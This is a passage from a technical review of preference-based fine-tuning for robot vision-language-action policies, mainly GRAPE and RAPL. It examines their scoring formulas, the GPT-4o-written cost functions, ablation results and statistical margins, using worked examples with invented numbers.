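A rollout with no costs gets a reward of 1, and the reward approaches 0 as the costs grow. Zhang and colleagues say they chose this form over a plain sum to capture how each stage depends on the ones before it, since an attempt that starts badly is unlikely to go well later. But multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the external reward ranks rollouts in the same order as a plain sum of costs would. The following invented costs for three attempts at the grape task illustrate this.

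| Attempt | Grasp | Move | Place | Sum of costs | External reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

Attempts B and C tie, even though C went wrong at the first stage and B at the second. The costs themselves must reflect any dependence between stages, for example when a bad grasp leads to a bad placement. The exponential keeps the external reward between 0 and 1, which matters once it is combined with other terms.

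The full score is

$$R(\zeta) = \lambda_1 \log \pi(\zeta) + \lambda_2 R_{\text{ext}}(\zeta) + \lambda_3 I_{\text{success}}(\zeta)$$

with published weights of 0.01, 0.01 and 2. The last term is the success label, 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, and it is there to make the ranking favour attempts that did the job.

The first term is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to its own actions in the rollout. Zhang and colleagues took the idea from work on self-rewarding models. They argue that both an outside judge and the model itself should confirm that a rollout is good, and they describe the term as a finer-grained stand-in for the yes-or-no success label. But a policy's confidence may not track the quality of its movements. If a policy confidently closes its gripper too early, that mistake gets a high score. The term also adds up log-probabilities over steps, and these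 are negative for a policy that picks tokens, so a long rollout tends to score lower than a short one.

This term is easy to compute only for token policies such as OpenVLA. For a flow-matching policy, a developer would have to approximate or drop it.

### Pairing the best with the worst

After scoring the rollouts for a task, the pipeline ranks them and forms pairs. The main text of the GRAPE paper describes pairing each of the top $m$ rollouts with each of the bottom $m$, which gives $m^2$ pairs. But the appendix describes a single pair per task, with the highest-scoring rollout preferred and the lowest-scoring one rejected. With five rollouts, $m$ could be at most 2 if the groups don't overlap. That would give four pairs per task, including one between the second-best and second-worst rollouts, which may differ very little.

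Zhang and colleagues kept 30 hardware rollouts, enough for one pair for each of the 15 tasks, which matches the appendix. The simulated data are harder to reconstruct. In Simpler-Env, which Xu and colleagues also used as a benchmark, the policy made five attempts per task and the dataset has 80 trajectories. For LIBERO, Zhang and colleagues report five trajectories for each sub-task. With four suites of ten sub-tasks each, that would make 200 trajectories, but they give the total as 20.

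All of these datasets are small. Building them mainly required the robot's 75 attempts on hardware, a few calls to pretrained models for each task, and a developer's time on the tolerances.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the policy on the pairs with TPO for one pass through the data. The improved policy can produce new rollouts for another round. In Simpler-Env, average success was 43.1% after the first round, 44.8% after the second and 44.9% after the third, so nearly all of the improvement came from the first set of pairs.

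### What the score added to success labels

The Simpler-Env tests covered 19 tasks in four groups: four tasks from the imitation data, three with new objects, eight with objects of changed size or collision shape, and four with reworded instructions. Zhang and colleagues trained the policy on pairs from the full score, then repeated the training with one term of the score removed each time. They also trained a version on random pairs, each with one success and one failure. The table gives success rates, with the four groups weighted equally in the average.

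| Training | Familiar tasks | New objects | Changed shapes | Reworded instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 28.0% | 32.7% | 29.5% | 28.0% | 29.5% |
| Random success-failure pairs | 35.5% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 36.5% | 34.6% |
| Score without success label | 32.0% | 34.7% | 31.8% | 39.0% | 34.4% |
| Score without external reward | 37.5% | 34.3% | 35.5% | 40.0% | 36.8% |
| Score without self-likelihood | 38.0% | 37.0% | 36.8% | 42.5% | 38.6% |
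| Full score | 43.0% | 40.7% | 41.8% | 47.0% | 43.1% |

Random success-failure pairs gave 5.1 of the 13.6 points that the policy gained over imitation. Ranking by the full score gave the other 8.5. Leaving out the success label lowered the result by 8.7 points, the largest drop from removing any single term, but that version still did better than imitation alone. This suggests that the costs and the policy's own likelihood carry some useful information when nobody checks the outcome.

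Zhang and colleagues don't state the number of trials per task. Every task's success rate is a multiple of 2%, which would be consistent with 50 trials. If there were 50, the standard error of the difference between two averages in the table is about 2.4 points. The advantage over random pairs is then about 3.5 standard errors, the effect of the external reward about 2.6, and that of the self-likelihood about 1.9.

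These calculations account only for chance in the test attempts. The paper doesn't report training seeds, and each row may come from a single training run. Training runs on identical pairs can differ a lot, as they did for Fan and colleagues. Such variation could reorder the middle rows, so the evidence that ranking by the full score beats random pairs is stronger than the evidence about how much each term contributes.

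Unless the datasets were the same size, part of the 8.5-point advantage over random pairs may also come from having more pairs. A policy with a success rate of about 30% fails all five attempts at roughly one task in six, and those tasks yield no success-failure pair. Ranking the five failures by the full score still produces a pair, perhaps between an attempt that dropped the carrot beside the plate and one that never touched it.

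The external reward also improved the result by 6.3 points. The reported effect is surprisingly large because the reward had a maximum of 1 and a weight of 0.01, so it could add at most 0.01 to a rollout's score and change only close rankings.

On LIBERO, the full method beat imitation by 2.7 points. The improvement was much larger on the real robot, where Zhang and colleagues tested 28 tasks with ten attempts each. The policy succeeded in 95 of the 280 attempts after imitation and 146 after preference training. A difference that large is very unlikely to come from chance variation between attempts. The improvement ranged from 5 points on reworded instructions to 27.5 points on unfamiliar objects. Zhang and colleagues ran the ablation only in simulation, so the hardware results don't show how much of the improvement came from the costs and how much from the success labels.

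Most of the 28 tasks were meant to test generalisation, but the policy may have seen some of them in preference training. The hardware preference data included three button-pressing and two knocking-down tasks, and the test of generalisation to new actions had the same number of each. If they were the same tasks, the policy had practised them. There may be a similar overlap in Simpler-Env, where five attempts at each of the four familiar tasks would account for only 20 of the dataset's 80 rollouts. The other 60 may have come from tasks meant to test generalisation.

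### Training for safety, speed or completion

A developer can redirect GRAPE by changing only the costs. Zhang and colleagues lowered the tolerance on the collision costs for a safety version and on the path costs for an efficiency version. The examples of generated code in their appendix go further, with only collision costs for safety and only path costs for efficiency.

On hardware, the imitation policy collided with something in 53.3% of attempts and took 142 steps on average. The collision rate was much lower for the safety version (29.8%) and slightly higher for the efficiency version (58.5%). The version trained for task completion took fewer steps than the imitation policy (132), even though its path costs had not been tightened. This may be because a successful attempt ends sooner than one that keeps failing, or because the self-likelihood term favours short rollouts.

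In one demonstration of how the objectives differ, the robot had to pick up a white box and put it in a black pot, with an obstacle in between. The imitation policy failed. The policy trained for completion delivered the box but hit the obstacle, and the policy trained for safety delivered it without a collision.

The rise in collision rate from 53.3% to 58.5% is too small to show that training for speed makes a robot collide more. Even if each rate came from all 280 attempts, the difference would be only slightly more than one standard error. In simulation, collisions fell instead, from 66.5% to 57.5% with the efficiency version.

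The two results are compatible if the effect of an omitted objective depends on the scene. A policy that has learned to take short paths will hit an obstacle more often when it is on the direct route. But if most collisions come from fumbling around the object, a policy that wastes fewer movements will collide less. A developer can't tell these cases apart from the efficiency costs, and so can't use them to predict whether collisions will rise or fall.

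The contrast between the safety and efficiency versions is much firmer, at almost 29 points on hardware. It doesn't show up in their success rates, which were too similar, so an objective that matters has to be included in the cost function, or at least measured in the evaluation. Adding an objective may also lower the success rate. In simulation, the safety version cut collisions to 46.0% but succeeded in 37.0% of attempts, compared with 43.1% for the completion version.

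### What later work kept and changed

These results are all for OpenVLA, a 2024 model that started with a success rate of about 30% in simulation. Newer policies fail less often, so ranking their attempts may bring smaller gains, and plain TPO even made π0.5 worse.

Xu and colleagues kept the stages and a version of TPO but replaced GPT-4o's code with their own hand-written rules. In their tests, online reinforcement learning performed much better than training on preference pairs. On the four familiar Simpler-Env tasks, GRAPE had reached 45.5% after three rounds. Xu and colleagues report 92.5% on those tasks for RL4VLA, which also fine-tunes OpenVLA but uses no preference pairs. The two methods started from different policies and used different amounts of practice. RL4VLA trained for 600,000 simulated steps, equivalent to 10,000 full-length attempts. That is feasible in a simulator, but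 on a real arm someone would have to reset the scene thousands of times, so a method that needs 75 attempts is still attractive there.

Stage scores are also used in online training. In *TGRPO* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, writes a function that gives each stage of a task a fixed score, and every step in the stage receives that score as its reward. The language model still defines progress, but the scores are used directly in reinforcement learning, without preference pairs. *Temporal GRPO* (2026) adds stage-dependent credit to a method that compares complete attempts by their outcomes, because that method can give the same credit to attempts that progressed through different stages. Xu and colleagues found that stage rewards matter most near the end of a task. Switching off the rewards for the final stage of stacking a cube or standing a peg upright reduced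 success by more than 20%, while switching them off early on did only moderate harm.

*Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, April 2026) is the closest descendant of GRAPE's ranking loop, which it applies to a robot's language. It uses a hierarchical VLA, in which a high-level vision-language model turns a broad instruction, such as putting all the blocks in a vertical line, into a smaller one, such as moving the green circle near the green star. A low-level VLA turns the smaller instruction into eight steps of movement. The aim was to make the smaller instruction match what the robot does, so that a person working with the robot can trust its description.

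The system uses the same loop as GRAPE. It produces several instruction-and-movement candidates for the same scene, and a scorer ranks them. The best becomes the preferred example and the worst the rejected one. But the scorer is a grounding model, which Wulff and colleagues trained on recordings with human captions. It converts the image and movement into one list of numbers and the instruction into another, and training makes the two lists more similar when they come from the same recording. The score is their similarity, so nobody has to define stages, keypoints or tolerances.

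Wulff and colleagues also replaced DPO with SimPO, a loss that needs no reference policy. It rewards a text $y$ for input $x$ by its average log-probability per token,

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the text's length, and asks the preferred text to beat the rejected one by a fixed margin. Doing without a reference policy saves memory. The update changes only the high-level model, so the preference pairs teach the system to choose different words and leave the low-level policy as it was.

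The results on held-out recordings of an arm pushing blocks are modest. Preference training, applied to a supervised model, reduced the instructions' word overlap with human captions (BLEU) from 0.111 to 0.063. The instructions didn't necessarily get worse, since a good instruction can use different words, and a measure of similarity in meaning barely changed (0.984 to 0.980). The average squared error of the predicted movements fell from 0.046 to 0.045, a change far smaller than the variation between recordings. In every version, the predicted movements had almost no directional agreement with the recorded ones, even when the low-level policy received the human caption, so this error is a poor measure of instruction quality. The tests also didn't measure whether a robot completed the task.

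The grounding model added no clear benefit. CLIP and SigLIP 2, two general-purpose image-text models that ignore the robot's movement, produced nearly the same results as scorers. Both the grounding model and the starting policy learned from captions, although Wulff and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid expensive captions. The grounding model's score is also narrower than GRAPE's, because it compares the words with the movement and does not measure progress on the task. A pair can score well if the robot pushes a block in an unhelpful direction and the instruction describes that push accurately.

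## What GRAPE's published cost functions measure and what they leave out

An appendix to the GRAPE paper contains nine of the cost functions that GPT-4o wrote, all for picking up a grape and putting it in a black bowl. Zhang and colleagues use them to illustrate three objectives (task completion, safety and efficiency), with one function per objective at each of three stages. Every function starts with a comment describing its purpose, but in six of the nine the code computes something else.

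### What the nine functions compute

The code assumes that the first keypoint in the list is the grape, the second is the bowl and any others are obstacles.

| Objective and stage | Purpose according to the comment | What the code returns |
|---|---|---|
| Completion, grasp | gripper lines up with the grape's centre | distance from gripper to grape |
| Completion, move | distance between grape and bowl | distance from gripper to bowl |
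| Completion, drop | grape rests in the bowl | distance from gripper to bowl |
| Safety, grasp | gripper approaches the grape from above | 0 if the gripper's second coordinate is larger than the grape's, otherwise 1 |
| Safety, move | grape is above the bowl | for each obstacle, the amount by which the gripper is closer than 0.1 |
| Safety, drop | gripper approaches the grape from above | 0 if the gripper's second coordinate is larger than the bowl's, otherwise 1 |
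| Efficiency, grasp | gripper lines up with the grape's centre | distance from gripper to grape, divided by 0.01 and rounded down |
| Efficiency, move | distance between grape and bowl | distance from gripper to bowl, divided by 0.01 and rounded down |
| Efficiency, drop | grape rests in the bowl | distance from gripper to bowl, divided by 0.01 and rounded down |

The first completion function matches its comment. The other two are identical, and neither uses the grape's position, so they return the same number whether or not the gripper is holding the grape. The drop function can penalize good behaviour, because a robot that releases the grape and lifts its gripper away ends up farther from the bowl than one that hovers over it without letting go.

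GRAPE's move and drop functions use the gripper's position instead of the grape's. The two positions nearly coincide while the robot is holding the grape, so the functions work if the grasp succeeded, but they can't detect that it failed. Using the grape's position would fix both functions. Xu and colleagues' hand-written rules in STARE-VLA use the object's position at these stages, but on a real robot that requires a tracker that can follow a grape between two fingers.

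Each function also scores a single moment. Zhang and colleagues don't specify which moment of a stage they used, or whether they combined several. If they used only the last moment, a collision halfway to the bowl would not affect the cost.

### Safety as height and clearance

Two of the safety functions test whether the gripper is above its target by comparing second coordinates, which is correct only if the second axis points up. The paper doesn't specify the coordinate system. Robot arms usually use the second coordinate for left and right and the third for height, in which case the functions would test whether the gripper is on one particular side of the target. In many camera coordinate systems, the second coordinate increases downwards, so the functions would favour a gripper below the target.

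Even with the right axis, a measurement error of a few millimetres can change the cost from 0 to 1, because the gripper and the grape are at nearly the same height at the end of a grasp.

The remaining safety function adds a cost when the gripper comes within 0.1 of an obstacle's keypoint, which is 10 centimetres if positions are in metres. It uses only the gripper's distance from the keypoints, so it doesn't account for the rest of the arm or whatever the gripper is holding. The robot's elbow could knock over a glass without adding a cost if the gripper were half a metre away. The function also doesn't account for the obstacle's shape. If a bottle is 25 centimetres tall with a single keypoint in the middle, the gripper can touch the top without adding a cost, because the top is 12.5 centimetres from the keypoint.

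The relative sizes of these costs are also odd. An obstacle keypoint can add at most 0.1, but a failed height test adds 1. With equal weights and no tolerance, a gripper that passes through an obstacle's keypoint keeps 90% of its external reward, while one that finishes its grasp a millimetre too low keeps 37%. An arm that never moves gets a perfect safety score if it starts above the grape and the bowl and away from the obstacles. The safety functions therefore need to be used with the success label, because otherwise a robot could score well by doing nothing.

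### Efficiency as straight-line distance

The efficiency functions convert the distance to the target into a number of one-centimetre steps. Apart from the rounding, they are the completion functions in different units. Neither set measures how far the gripper travelled, which would be

$$\text{path length} = \sum_{t} \lVert g_{t+1} - g_t \rVert$$

where $g_t$ is the gripper's position at step $t$. They don't measure time either, although the recording contains it as a count of steps. One arm might move 30 centimetres straight to the grape, and another might wander for 90 centimetres. If both stop at the same point, their final costs are equal.

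Measuring at the start of the stage wouldn't help, because all attempts at a task begin from the same arrangement and would have the same cost for the grasping stage. Adding up the distance at every step would penalize a slow approach, but it would do so for the completion functions as well.

The change of units affects the external reward because the reward falls exponentially as the cost rises. A gripper 5 centimetres from its target has a completion cost of 0.05, which multiplies the reward by 0.95, and an efficiency cost of 5, which multiplies it by 0.007. Unless a developer sets a generous tolerance or a small weight, nearly every attempt gets an efficiency reward close to zero.

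On the real robot, the efficiency version took about six fewer steps on average than the completion version. The published functions give little reason to expect even this small difference, which could come from the tolerances, different code for other tasks, or chance.

### A miss that costs as much as a delivery

The following invented distances, in metres, illustrate the completion functions. In rollout A, the robot grips the grape and delivers it to the bowl. In rollout B, the gripper closes 3 centimetres from the grape and moves empty to the bowl. All weights are 1 and all tolerances are zero.

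| Rollout | Grasp | Move | Drop | Total cost | External reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, delivers the grape | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.896 |
| B, misses the grape | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.896 |

Rollout A's grasp is 2 centimetres better than B's, but B stops its empty gripper 1 centimetre closer to the bowl at each of the two later stages. Their costs are therefore equal, and of the two outside signals in GRAPE's score, only the success label can distinguish the rollouts.

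Adding a tolerance can make the result worse. Suppose a developer ignores errors of up to 2 centimetres by subtracting 0.02 from each distance, with a minimum of zero. A's cost is now 0 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06, and B's is 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.05. B, the miss, therefore has the higher external reward, 0.951 against 0.942.

Using the grape's position in the last two functions would solve the problem. If B leaves the grape 30 centimetres from the bowl, B's costs become 0.03, 0.30 and 0.30, and its external reward falls to 0.533. A's reward stays at about 0.896 because in A the grape moves with the gripper.

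### How much the costs count in the final score

Even a corrected cost would have little influence under GRAPE's published weights. The external reward can add at most 0.01 to a rollout's score. The policy's log-likelihood of its own actions is also weighted by 0.01, so a log-likelihood difference of 1 between two rollouts is enough to cancel the largest possible external reward. That is a tiny difference for a whole rollout, averaging about 0.007 per step over 140 steps.

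To compare the three terms, suppose the log-probability averages −2 per step and attempts at a task take 120 to 160 steps.

| Term | Value before weighting | Weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-likelihood | −320 to −240 | 0.01 | −3.2 to −2.4 |
| External reward | 0 to 1 | 0.01 | 0 to 0.01 |
| Success label | 0 or 1 | 2 | 0 or 2 |

The success label normally determines whether a success ranks above a failure. Among attempts with the same outcome, the self-likelihood almost always determines the ranking. Its range here is 0.8, which is 80 times the most that the external reward can add. The corrected code in the grape example separates A from B by 0.363, but that gap shrinks to less than 0.004 in the final score.

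Zhang and colleagues chose the weights to make the three terms contribute comparably, based on the terms' distributions in preliminary experiments. That is plausible for the self-likelihood and the success label. For the external reward to contribute as much, its values would have to vary by about a hundred, which the published formula doesn't allow.

The external reward cannot exceed 1, because the formula replaces negative costs with zero, and none of the nine published functions can return a negative cost anyway. The prompt does permit negative costs, since it defines a constraint as satisfied when its cost is zero or less. Software that subtracted the tolerances without replacing negative results with zero could therefore produce rewards far above 1. For example, a total cost of −5 would give a reward of 148.

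Two of GRAPE's results suggest the experiments may have used a different scaling from the one in the paper. In one, an ablation, leaving out the external reward lowered average success by 6.3 points. Suppose all five attempts at a task fail and their log-likelihoods follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20. The top two would then be within 1 of each other about 6% of the time, and only in those cases could the external reward change which attempt is preferred. The same holds for the bottom two and the rejected attempt. Such rare changes to the pairs would hardly explain a 6.3-point difference, though variation between training runs might account for some of it.

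The other result is that the safety and efficiency versions' collision rates on the real robot differed by almost 29 points. On the project's website, Zhang and colleagues say they selected the safe rollouts by the combined score. Under the published weights, replacing safety costs with efficiency costs changes a rollout's score by no more than 0.01, so both versions would train on almost the same pairs if they started from the same rollouts. The costs therefore probably had more influence than the published weights would give them, and the released software may compute the score differently.

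The ablation also recorded how often the policy grasped the object. Training on the full score gave an average grasp rate of 67.3%, compared with 58.9% without the external reward. The ratio of successes to grasps was almost the same, at 64% with the external reward and 63% without it, so the reward seems to have improved grasping but hardly changed what happened afterwards. This fits the published code, where only the grasping function measures anything about the object the robot is supposed to move. But the evidence is weak, because leaving out either of the other two terms produced the same pattern. Grasping may have been the part of the task with the most room for improvement.

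### What the prompt assumes

The paper also includes the prompt, which explains most of the mismatched comments. Its carrot-and-plate example lists requirements for each stage. GPT-4o's comments repeat those requirements with "grape" in place of "carrot" and "bowl" in place of "plate", so they don't always describe what the code computes.

GPT-4o even copied a mistake from the example, which requires the gripper to approach the carrot from above in the final stage, when it is already holding the carrot. A comment in the third safety function repeats this requirement for the grape, but the function's code compares the gripper with the bowl. One useful requirement was lost, as none of the nine functions tests whether the object bounces out after the robot releases it.

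Several of the prompt's instructions make assumptions about the task. One requires grasping to be a separate stage, which suits picking and placing. But five of the 15 tasks in GRAPE's hardware preference data involved pressing a button or knocking something over, which need no grasp. For such tasks, Zhang and colleagues had to redefine a "successful grasp" in their evaluation as approaching and manipulating the target correctly.

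The example also assumes that approaching from above is safe, which is reasonable for a carrot on an open table. But a robot taking a cup from under a shelf has to approach from the side, and knocking over a bottle usually requires a sideways push. A height test would penalize the correct movement in both cases.

GRAPE prompts GPT-4o to avoid path constraints for deformable objects such as towels. These constraints are hard to write because a few points don't describe the shape of a crumpled cloth. But the published efficiency code consists only of path constraints, so if GPT-4o followed the instruction for a folding task, the efficiency version would have no costs left and every attempt would get an external reward of 1.

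The cost functions also receive only the gripper's position and some keypoints, so they can't detect whether the gripper is open, how hard it is squeezing or how long the stage took. They can estimate an object's tilt from two keypoints, and the prompt suggests using pairs of points this way. For a fragile object, though, force may be the most important measurement, and GPT-4o has no way to include it.

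The code also depends on the order of the keypoints. The prompt numbers them in list order but doesn't specify which object comes first. Two of the functions GPT-4o wrote include a note that the second keypoint is assumed to be the bowl. If the list held two points on the grape before the bowl, the function for moving the grape would reward the gripper for staying where the grape had been, and the safety function would treat the bowl as an obstacle.

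### Finding the errors

Nine functions for one task are too few to estimate how often language models write faulty cost functions. Huang and colleagues provide a broader measure in ReKep, where they found a 24-point gap in success between generated and annotated constraints. However, that gap also reflects badly chosen keypoints, and it was measured in planning rather than ranking. In a ranking, a faulty cost function may have no effect if the success label decides the preference, or it may reverse the preference.

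The model can make a mistake when it interprets the request, divides the task into stages, or writes code to measure each stage. If it did each of these three steps correctly 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, about 73% of the cost functions would be entirely correct. Longer tasks have more stages and so more chances for a mistake.

Running the code catches only some of these mistakes. A missing variable or a misspelled function name causes a crash, but all nine GRAPE functions are valid Python that returns a number. The comments don't help much either, because they repeat the request. A reviewer has to follow the variables through the code. This takes a few seconds for the function that scores moving the grape to the bowl, because the grape's keypoint never appears in it.

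A program could make the same check by shifting one keypoint at a time and recording whether the cost changes. In the completion functions for moving and dropping, the cost doesn't depend on where the grape is. This test would find functions that ignore the relevant object, but not those that use the right object along the wrong axis.

A developer can check a cost function by scoring a few recordings whose correct order is obvious. One recording might show a clean delivery to a bowl, another an empty gripper travelling to the bowl, and a third an arm knocking over a glass. If the function gives the empty gripper the same score as the delivery, something is wrong. GRAPE already produces a success label for every attempt, so its developers could also measure how often a success has a lower cost than a failure of the same task. Success labels can't validate safety costs, because a successful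 attempt may still hit something. Somebody would have to mark the collisions in at least a few recordings.

An undetected error in a cost function does more damage the more the policy can exploit it. In online reinforcement learning, a policy may train against the same function for hundreds of thousands of steps. If that function rewarded the gripper for being near the bowl, the policy could learn to move there without picking up the grape. GRAPE uses its costs only to choose among five attempts the policy has already made, so an attempt with an empty gripper can win only if the policy happens to produce one and the other terms of the score don't outweigh the error. Repeated rounds increase the risk because each round makes the winning behaviour more common in the next.

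### Why a readable cost is still useful

All of the errors described here are visible because the cost functions are code. Anyone can see that the function that should measure the grape's distance to the bowl leaves out the grape, and can fix the error by changing one variable. A computer can then rescore the old recordings and form new pairs, if the recordings include the grape's position. This would take little time for GRAPE's 75 hardware rollouts. If people had ranked the rollouts and all overlooked the same thing, someone would have to explain the mistake and ask them to watch the recordings again.

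A language model can do some of the revising. *A Real-to-Sim-to-Real Approach to Robotic Manipulation* (Patel, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses rewards that, much like GRAPE's costs, are Python functions of keypoints in the scene. A vision-language model writes them from a free-form instruction and camera images with depth information, then refines them over a task with several steps. Feedback can therefore change the definition of a good attempt, which in GRAPE stays fixed unless a developer edits the code or its settings. But a revision helps only if the feedback exposes the error, and the total cost of rollout B alone doesn't show that the gripper was empty.

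People can also determine how much each cost should count, which is the hardest part to write down. In *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration (Student Abstract)*, Liu, Kong and Zhang (2026) have a language model write several partial reward functions and then use human preferences to set the weights between them. They report better performance than expert-designed rewards on most of their tasks. The same approach could replace the hand-set weights and tolerances in GRAPE. If people consistently preferred slower attempts that avoided a glass, the weight on clearance would rise until those attempts scored higher.

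Learned weights can't add a quantity that none of the functions measures. The distance from gripper to bowl is the same whether the gripper is full or empty, no matter how heavily that distance is weighted. A person who watched rollout B would see that the grape was still on the table without being told to check.

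## Twenty human rankings expanded into two hundred: RAPL

A robot can pick up a bag of chips and still crush the chips. A success check would accept the attempt, as would a cost function that measured only the gripper's distance from the bag. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) chose three tasks in which the user cares how the robot handles the object. The user wanted the robot to hold a bag of chips by its edges instead of squeezing the middle, and to lift a cup by its handle without touching the inside. The user also wanted it to pick up a fork by the handle, not the tines, and place it gently in a bowl instead of dropping it from a height.

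A person can judge these preferences by watching the videos, without the object tracking that a written rule would need. But this is slow, and in these experiments collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day, or roughly two and a half minutes per ranking, assuming an eight-hour working day. Tian and colleagues propose representation-aligned preference-based learning (RAPL), which needs only 20 human rankings per task. It learns a score from those 20 and uses it to produce 200 more rankings automatically.

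### How a ranking becomes a score

For each task, Tian and colleagues first trained a single-task diffusion policy, not a generalist one, on 100 demonstrations that included several ways of doing the task. They ran each policy from varied starting arrangements, recorded the attempts and asked the user to rank the videos in groups of three.

The rankings are used to retrain a vision encoder, a network that turns a camera image into a list of numbers. An off-the-shelf encoder may produce nearly the same numbers for a gripper on the edge of the bag and a gripper on the middle, because most of the image is identical. Retraining should increase the difference. The method assumes that good attempts look alike, so the best video in a group should be closer to the second-best than to the worst. If $d$ is the distance between two videos, the probability of the user's ranking is

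$$P = \frac{e^{-d(\text{best},\,\text{second})}}{e^{-d(\text{best},\,\text{second})} + e^{-d(\text{best},\,\text{worst})}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with distances in place of scores. Training adjusts the encoder to make the 20 rankings as probable as possible.

The distance comes from optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that began with the problem of moving a pile of earth into a new shape with the least work. Here, each frame of one video is a small pile, and each frame of the other video is a hole to fill. Moving earth between two frames costs more the more their encoder outputs differ. The distance between the videos is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

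$$d = \min_{\mu} \sum_{t,\,t'} \mu_{t,t'}\, c_{t,t'}$$

where $c_{t,t'}$ is the difference between frame $t$ of one video and frame $t'$ of the other, and $\mu_{t,t'}$ is the amount moved between them. (The paper prints this distance with a minus sign, which would reverse the rankings and is probably a slip.)

The following invented costs compare two rollouts with a preferred video of three frames.

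| Frame of the rollout | Cost to "approach" | Cost to "grip on edge" | Cost to "bag lifted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: approach | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| A: grip on edge | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| A: bag lifted | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B: approach | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B: grip on middle | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B: bag lifted, squeezed | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

For both A and B, the plan with the smallest total distance matches the frames in order. Each frame has a third of the weight, so A's distance is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2)/3 = 0.13 and B's is (0.1 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3 = 0.50. The score is the negative of the distance, so A is preferred.

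To make a synthetic ranking, the software compares two action sequences that the policy generated from the same starting image and marks the one whose video scores higher as preferred. Tian and colleagues then trained the policy on 200 such pairs with DPO.

The distance doesn't depend on the order of the frames. It also doesn't depend on overall speed, because showing every frame twice leaves each part of the video with the same share of the total weight. The score therefore can't reflect a preference for a faster robot, even if the user ranks the faster videos first.

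### The test on a real robot

Tian and colleagues tested each policy in 15 random arrangements per task, and the user graded each attempt as good or bad. The alignment score is the share of good attempts. For comparison, they trained one policy on 100 rankings labelled by hand. They trained other policies on labels from a standard reward model, a network that learns from the rankings to score images without comparing them with a preferred video.

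| Source of the labels | Cup | Fork | Chip bag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| 100 rankings labelled by hand | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| RAPL, 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Standard reward model, same 20 rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| Standard reward model, 60 human rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 |

Fifteen attempts are only enough to detect large differences. A score near 0.5 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.25 in either direction, and two such scores must differ by about 0.35 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. RAPL's improvement on the cup, from 0.2 to 0.8, is well above that threshold, but its improvements of 0.3 on the other two tasks are below it. The standard reward model lowered the fork score from 0.2 to 0.1, a difference of only one or two attempts, so this result doesn't show that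 the training did harm.

Combining the tasks gives firmer results. The starting policy did what the user wanted in 12 of 45 attempts and the RAPL policy in about 30, a difference of about four standard errors. The standard reward model trained on the same 20 rankings produced no improvement on average. With 60 rankings it did better, and RAPL's remaining lead of 0.17 could be due to chance.

RAPL matched the hand labels on average, but a true gap of up to 0.2 in either direction would also fit the data. Determining whether such a gap exists would take many more trials. Separating success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 trials per policy, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning. Detecting a 20-point difference requires 57 pairs of trials if both policies start from the same arrangements, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026). Few hardware studies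 run that many. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) puts the usual number at 10 to 60.

The way the robot chose its actions also affects these scores. In each arrangement, the software sampled 100 motion plans from the policy, grouped them into four types and carried out the most likely type. If 55 plans grip the cup by the rim and 45 by the handle, training that only reverses those numbers changes the attempt from bad to good. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that 80% of the policy's plans use the handle.

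### How much human work RAPL saves

Tian and colleagues describe the saving as fivefold, with 20 rankings instead of 100. But ranking three videos gives three pairwise comparisons, so 20 rankings give 60. If each of the 100 hand labels covered just one pair, the user made 60 comparisons instead of 100. The saving in viewing time would be larger, with 60 videos to watch instead of 200.

RAPL still needs robot time, because its synthetic rankings require recorded attempts. Five attempts from the same starting arrangement give ten pairs, so 200 pairs would take at least 100 attempts at that rate. If every pair used two new attempts, 200 pairs would take 400.

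The hardware test also has no policy trained directly on the 20 human rankings, so it's unclear how much expanding them to 200 added. The policy trained on hand labels had half as many pairs as the RAPL policy, so the two differed in the amount of data as well as label accuracy.

Which videos the user ranks may matter as much as how many. If the user cares only about the grip and 20% of the videos show the right one, three randomly chosen videos will include exactly two good ones about 10% of the time. Only rankings of those groups directly train the encoder to place good grips together and bad grips further away. With one good video, the second-best and worst both show a bad grip, so their order reflects some other difference or none. Twenty rankings of random groups would include about two with exactly two good videos, compared with seven or eight if half the videos were good. A developer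 could get more from the same 20 rankings by roughly sorting the videos first and choosing a balanced set.

### More rankings, from a simulated human

Tian and colleagues varied the number of rankings only in simulation, where a program took the human's place and ranked videos by a known formula. A robot arm had to push two objects to a goal while keeping them together. The formula penalised the farther object's distance from the goal and the distance between the two objects.

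| Rankings used by RAPL | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | about 45% |
| 50 | about 58% |
| 100 | about 65% |
| 150 | about 70% |

Training directly on the formula also gave about 70%, so RAPL matched it with 150 rankings. A standard reward model trained on the same 150 rankings reached no more than about 10%, and doubling its rankings to 300 helped only slightly. Maps of which parts of the image influenced each encoder show that the standard model relied heavily on the robot arm and the background, while RAPL's encoder relied on the objects, the points of contact and the goal, which may explain the difference.

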